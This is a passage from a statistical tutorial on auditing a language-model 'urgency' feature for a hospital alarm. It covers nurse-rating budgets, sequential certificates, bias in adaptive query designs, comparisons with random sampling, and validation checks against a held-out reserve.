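| Test rival descriptions on new messages | 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Try 10,000 drug names in a scored emergency | 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Set aside a random sample for the final check | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Test the effect on the model's answers (optional) | 0 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
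| **Total** | **60,200** | **50,360** | **1,010** | **360** |

The nurses' share will take about 17 hours at one message a minute. The overall firing rate isn't on the sheet because the first row gives it exactly, without any ratings.

The auditor has 120 ratings for estimating the thresholds, or 60 per format. With an unknown slope and two messages per template, the 95% interval should be about ±0.5 points for each threshold and about ±0.7 points for the difference between them, which is narrow enough to detect a difference of one point. She can stop earlier if the intervals are already that narrow and she has tested enough of the scale to trust the shape of the curve.

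For the certificate, she allows 360 clear emergencies, twice the minimum for a feature that fires on 95% of them. The sheet has 450 ratings because she assumes the nurse will confirm only 80% of the messages that the language model scored as emergencies. If the true rate is 95% and she bets on 95%, she has about a 90% chance of reaching a capital of 20 within 360 emergencies. If she doesn't reach it, she reports the claim as unresolved. The certificate covers only emergencies that the language model identified. To cover all of them, the nurse would have to score about 7,200 random messages, which would take 120 hours.

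The alarm itself needs no interventions. The last task is for a hospital that also wants to know whether the feature affects the model's answers.

If the nurses have only 12 hours, the easiest way to reduce the number of ratings is to lower the threshold for clear emergencies from 90% to 85%. The certificate then takes about 150 ratings instead of 450, and the total falls to about 710.

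## Checking the result against random sampling

The auditor now has a threshold for the urgency feature and an interval around it. She chose most of her test messages using a model of the feature's response curve. If that model is wrong, she may never have tested the messages that would have revealed the error.

### Queries that never test the model

Suppose the activation equals the square of urgency, which is measured from 0 to 1, but the auditor fits a straight line. The most informative queries for a straight line are at the two ends of the scale, so an adaptive rule puts half of her messages at 0 and half at 1. The resulting line, $y = x$, fits her data as well as the noise allows. It is least accurate in the middle, where she has no data. Its squared error, averaged over the scale, is 1/30. Spreading her messages evenly would have given the line $y = x - 1/6$, with a squared error of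 1/180.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split this kind of error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true curve, $\hat f$ the fitted one and $\bar f$ the best curve of the assumed shape. The average squared error over the target inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f - f^*)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\right].$$

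In the example, the three parts are 1/180, 1/36 and 0. No choice of queries can reduce the first part. The second comes entirely from where the auditor put her messages. The third can be negative for other curves, and then the two kinds of error partly cancel. Tang and colleagues designed a rule that favors inputs that make the errors cancel, as well as informative and representative ones. In three simulated problems with a wrong model, this rule led to better predictions than random selection or a rule based on information alone. In two of the three, its inputs were also the least representative of any method's, so an unrepresentative sample can still lead to good predictions.

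However, the usual rule of choosing queries by expected information gain can do worse than random sampling when the model is wrong. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each, in which the true curve was a parabola. When they fitted a parabola, the rule reduced the error faster than random sampling, though both methods ended at the same level. When they fitted a straight line, the rule's queries led to worse predictions than random ones. They found the same in simulated choices between gambles when the simulated people followed a different theory from the model's. Adaptive choice tended to do more harm the further the model was from the truth.

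In the straight-line case, assuming ten times the actual noise removed the harm, because the model no longer ruled out alternatives so confidently. But an auditor who assumes extra noise will learn less from each query. Sloman and colleagues also recommend testing the model's shape and adding some exploratory queries.

### A slope that comes out too steep

Choosing levels adaptively can distort a fitted curve even when the assumed shape is right. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, compared staircases with randomly drawn levels, simulating 25 to 100 participants with 25 to 100 trials each. Staircases made the estimated slopes too steep, especially in smaller experiments, and gave a larger overall slope error than random levels. They hardly affected the midpoint, and estimated it slightly better when participants didn't differ.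 Kaernbach (2001), in *Slope bias of psychometric functions derived from adaptive data*, had already studied this slope bias in simulated runs of 10 to 100 trials.

Kristensen and colleagues explain it with a formula for the estimated firing rate at a single level. If $T$ is the number of queries at that level and $\hat p$ is the share of them on which the feature fires, then

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat p) = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, \hat p)}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

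Suppose the feature fires on 80% of messages at level 8. The auditor runs one message there. If the feature fires, she moves down the scale and doesn't return to level 8. If it doesn't, she runs one more message there. Her estimate is then 100% with probability 0.80, 50% with probability 0.16 and 0% with probability 0.04, which averages 88%. The average is too high because a firing on the first message ends testing at that level, so no later result can lower the estimate. The formula gives the same bias of 8 points, since the covariance is −0.096 and she runs 1.2 messages on average.

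The reverse happens at level 4, where the feature fires on 20% of messages. If she moves up a level when the first message doesn't make the feature fire, and runs a second message only when it does, her estimate averages 12%. An S-shaped curve through 12% and 88% is 44% steeper than one through 20% and 80%, but has the same midpoint.

The slope bias shrinks as results accumulate, unlike the bias in averages that importance weights correct. An average over mostly borderline messages stays wrong however many of them she runs. To estimate the slope bias, she can simulate her procedure 1,000 times on the fitted curve, with the same number of queries, and fit a new curve each time. If the fitted curve has a $k$ of 1.5 and the simulated estimates average 1.8, her estimate is probably about a fifth too high. If the hospital needs only the threshold, she can mostly ignore this bias.

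### What remains valid

The formula for fitting the curve doesn't change. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_t p(y_t \mid u_t, \theta, k)\; p(u_t \mid \text{earlier levels and results}).$$

The auditor's rule for choosing the next level $u_t$ uses only what she has already seen. The second factor therefore doesn't contain the unknown threshold or slope, so it doesn't affect the best-fitting curve or the posterior. Both are the same as if she had fixed the levels in advance. With enough queries, the estimates are also as reliable as usual. The slope estimate is biased in short runs because bias is an average over all the results she might have got, and different results would have led her to different queries.

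According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about the unknowns, so an auditor's reason for stopping data collection shouldn't matter. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, distinguishes three meanings of the common claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The second is calibration, meaning that if the prior is right, 95% of the features to which the auditor gives a 95% probability of being good enough are good enough. The third concerns how often she would be misled if the feature were not good enough.

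A correct posterior doesn't guarantee that an audit will rarely pass bad features. Suppose an auditor starts with a flat prior on the firing rate and stops as soon as the posterior probability that it exceeds 90% reaches 95%. If the true rate is exactly 90%, she is certain to stop and pass the feature eventually. Her posterior is still correct by the rules of probability, and it is well calibrated across features whose rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. But a hospital that has just one feature can't use either fact to work out how often such an audit would pass a bad one.

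That question is about the procedure, so the auditor can't answer it from the likelihood. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) defends the view that the real significance level of a sequential trial is the chance of a nominally significant result at any of the points where the experimenter might have stopped. For a claim with a stated error rate, the auditor should use a certificate, which limits that chance to 5% by requiring the capital to reach 20. She can also report a posterior interval for the threshold if she states the prior and doesn't present the interval's 95% as an error rate.

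### When random queries do nearly as well

Some questions leave little to gain from choosing. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, studied how to identify a system that responds to inputs over time, given a list of possible models. For each wrong model, a matrix $W$ measures how well different inputs separate it from the true one. With a single rival and little information from the noise,

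$$\frac{\text{measurements with random inputs}}{\text{measurements with the best inputs}} \approx \frac{\lambda_{\max}(W)}{\lambda_{\mathrm{mean}}(W)},$$

where the right-hand side compares the largest eigenvalue of $W$ with the average one. If one input matters and nine don't, the ratio is 10, because random inputs waste nine-tenths of their effort. If all the eigenvalues are equal, random inputs are already the best possible.

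In one of their simulations, the four possible models differed in only two respects, and chosen inputs did far better than random ones. In another, the team added 20 models scattered at random around the true one, and random inputs still did worse than their method, but by much less. The gain is large when the uncertainty has a known structure. If two descriptions of the urgency feature disagree about 2% of messages, choosing those messages can reduce the number the auditor has to test by up to a factor of 50, compared with at most a factor of 2 if they disagree about half of all messages.

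The gain also depends on whether the method suits the question. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, simulated networks of 100 neurons whose activity mainly follows three hidden variables. Each adaptive method chose 80% of the stimulations, and the other 20% went to random neurons so that the method wouldn't get stuck. In a network that strongly amplifies some signals before they die away, the best method learned the hidden dynamics as well from 19 stimulations as it could have from 1,000 random ones. An older adaptive method needed 313. But when the goal was to learn the connections of the whole network to a given accuracy, the older method needed 74 stimulations, while the method that had needed 19 for the hidden dynamics needed 193.

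The same benchmark contains some evidence against the warning about wrong models. When Müller and colleagues fitted linear models to nonlinear networks, chosen stimulations still led to better predictions than random ones in two of the three networks. In the third, no method produced good predictions.

Comparisons in other fields are just as mixed. *ScreenShot* (2026) looks for effective drug combinations. On one dataset, 300 adaptively chosen tests found about 85% of them, compared with 76% for 300 random tests. Across three datasets, adaptive choice needed a third to a half as many tests as random choice to find the same number. *Benchmarking Active Spot Selection for Cost-Efficient Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026) tested four adaptive strategies for choosing where in a tissue sample to measure gene activity. With 5% or 10% of the available spots, most did worse than random selection. With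 30% or 50%, they did better, but the improvement was smaller than the variation in results between parts of the data.

*AgentSSL* (2026) compared ways to pick the best of several trained models using at most 25 labels. On the baseline tasks, labelling randomly chosen examples led to the best choices on average, and the results varied less than with Active Testing, the method of Kossen and colleagues. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection is hard to outperform when choosing preference data to train language models. These tasks differ too much to establish a rule, but the clearest gain over random selection came in a search for rare successes, and random selection often did better when budgets were small.

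Comparing adaptive with random sampling fairly requires several runs of the random method. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that the reported performance of random sampling has differed by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings. It recommends publishing the learning curves of both methods so readers can see whether an advantage holds at every budget.

The auditor doesn't need a second audit to estimate how many ratings she saved. In the earlier example, patients' messages split 80:15:5 between the three bands of urgency, with scores spread evenly within each band. With a threshold of 6 and a $k$ of 1.5, the average of $p(1-p)$ over these messages is 0.038, compared with 0.25 at the threshold. Random messages would have taken up to 6.6 times as many ratings to locate the threshold, if she already knew the slope. That saving is worth the extra effort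 when each rating takes a minute of a nurse's time.

### Five checks, in order

1. **Score a reserve of random target messages.** The auditor should set these aside before her first query and never use them to choose queries or fit the curve. They reveal failures in places that the adaptive rule didn't visit. Random queries mixed into an adaptive run can't replace them, because those queries have already shaped the curve. Like any random sample, though, the reserve can miss rare cases.

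2. **Compare predicted and observed firing.** This reveals a curve of the wrong shape or in the wrong place. She should compare the counts separately by urgency, format and length, since 15 extra firings in plain prose and 15 missing ones in the web form would cancel in the total.

3. **Have a different writer reword some of the test messages.** This reveals a feature that responds to one writer's habits. The nurse should score the new versions without seeing the originals, and the auditor should keep the pairs with equal scores. Suppose that in 40 such pairs, the feature fires on only the original 12 times and on only the new version 3 times. If the writer made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. Equal numbers in both directions would suggest ordinary nuisance variation.

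4. **Use a fresh split for any feature picked by its score.** This reveals luck in the selection, like the drop in $d'$ from 6 to 2 that Wu and colleagues found. All notes by the same clinician or from the same template should go on the same side of the split, or the fresh half won't really be fresh.

5. **Run the adaptive procedure again from another prior.** Reanalysing the old results with a new prior takes no queries and shows how much the prior still matters. A second run with new messages also reveals whether early results sent the search the wrong way. She could start one run at level 3 and the other at level 9, which may expose a curve that peaks and falls, the case in which Chopin and colleagues found errors of over 4,000%. If each threshold has a standard error of 0.25 points, the two can differ by up to 0.7 points without giving cause for concern.

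### When the reserve disagrees with the curve

Suppose the hospital wants to use the alarm on its out-of-hours inbox, where serious messages are more common. The auditor has set aside 200 random messages from this inbox, and the nurse scores 100 of them. Given these scores, the curve predicts that the feature will fire on 30 messages, but it fires on 45.

If each of the 100 messages had a 30% chance of making the feature fire, the expected number of firings would be 30, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = 4.6$. The observed 45 firings are 3.3 standard deviations above that, and the exact probability of 45 or more is 0.11%, or about 1 in 900.

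In reality, the chances differ between messages, which makes the total easier to predict:

| Urgency | Low | Borderline | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Predicted chance of firing | 2% | 50% | 94% | |
| Predicted firings | 1.2 | 10 | 18.8 | 30 |
| Observed firings | 14 | 12 | 19 | 45 |
| Predicted with a threshold 1.3 points lower | 7.5 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 45 |

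The standard deviation is now only 2.7, but the curve is also uncertain. The standard error of 0.25 points in the threshold adds a similar amount of uncertainty, which brings the combined standard deviation to 3.9. The result is still almost four standard deviations from the prediction, so chance is a poor explanation. If the feature had fired on 35 messages, she would have had no reason to change the curve.

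Lowering the threshold by 1.3 points would make the total match, but she shouldn't do it because, as the last row shows, the new curve would predict far too many firings on borderline messages and too few on trivial ones. Nearly all of the excess is false alarms on low-urgency messages.

She should first rule out a mistake, such as a different firing level or a different version of the network. Then she should read the 14 messages. If the feature wrongly fires on one token in 1,000, she would expect about 14 of 60 messages to contain a false alarm when each is 265 tokens long. If the 14 are mostly long, she can let the guess rate depend on length, run new queries on trivial messages of various lengths, and fit the curve again.

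She revised the curve because of the first 100 reserve messages, so she has to test the new one on the other 100. Until it passes, she should tell the hospital that the old curve underestimates false alarms in the out-of-hours inbox.

### What another auditor needs

To repeat the audit, someone else needs to know:

- the exact version of the network, the layer and the feature, with the firing level and the rule for turning activations on tokens into one result per message
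- the source and target collections, with their dates and filters, and how the auditor drew the reserve
- the urgency scale, the nurse's instructions and how well two nurses agreed
- the family of curves, the prior and its limits, the acquisition rule, the share of random queries and the random seed
- the stopping rule as it stood before the first query, and any later changes
- every query in order, with its text, urgency score, activation and probability of selection
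- how many features and descriptions the auditor tried before settling on these
- the results of all five checks, including any that failed, and how much of the reserve remains unused

The selection probabilities let another auditor calculate importance weights for a different target. The failed checks matter because a curve that passed on its third reserve sample had three chances to pass.

A hospital usually can't publish its patients' messages, but it can release the scores, activations and measured properties, and the full text of any messages the auditor wrote for the tests. Another auditor could then refit the curve from the released data, rerun the test messages, and test the threshold on a random sample from her own hospital's inbox.
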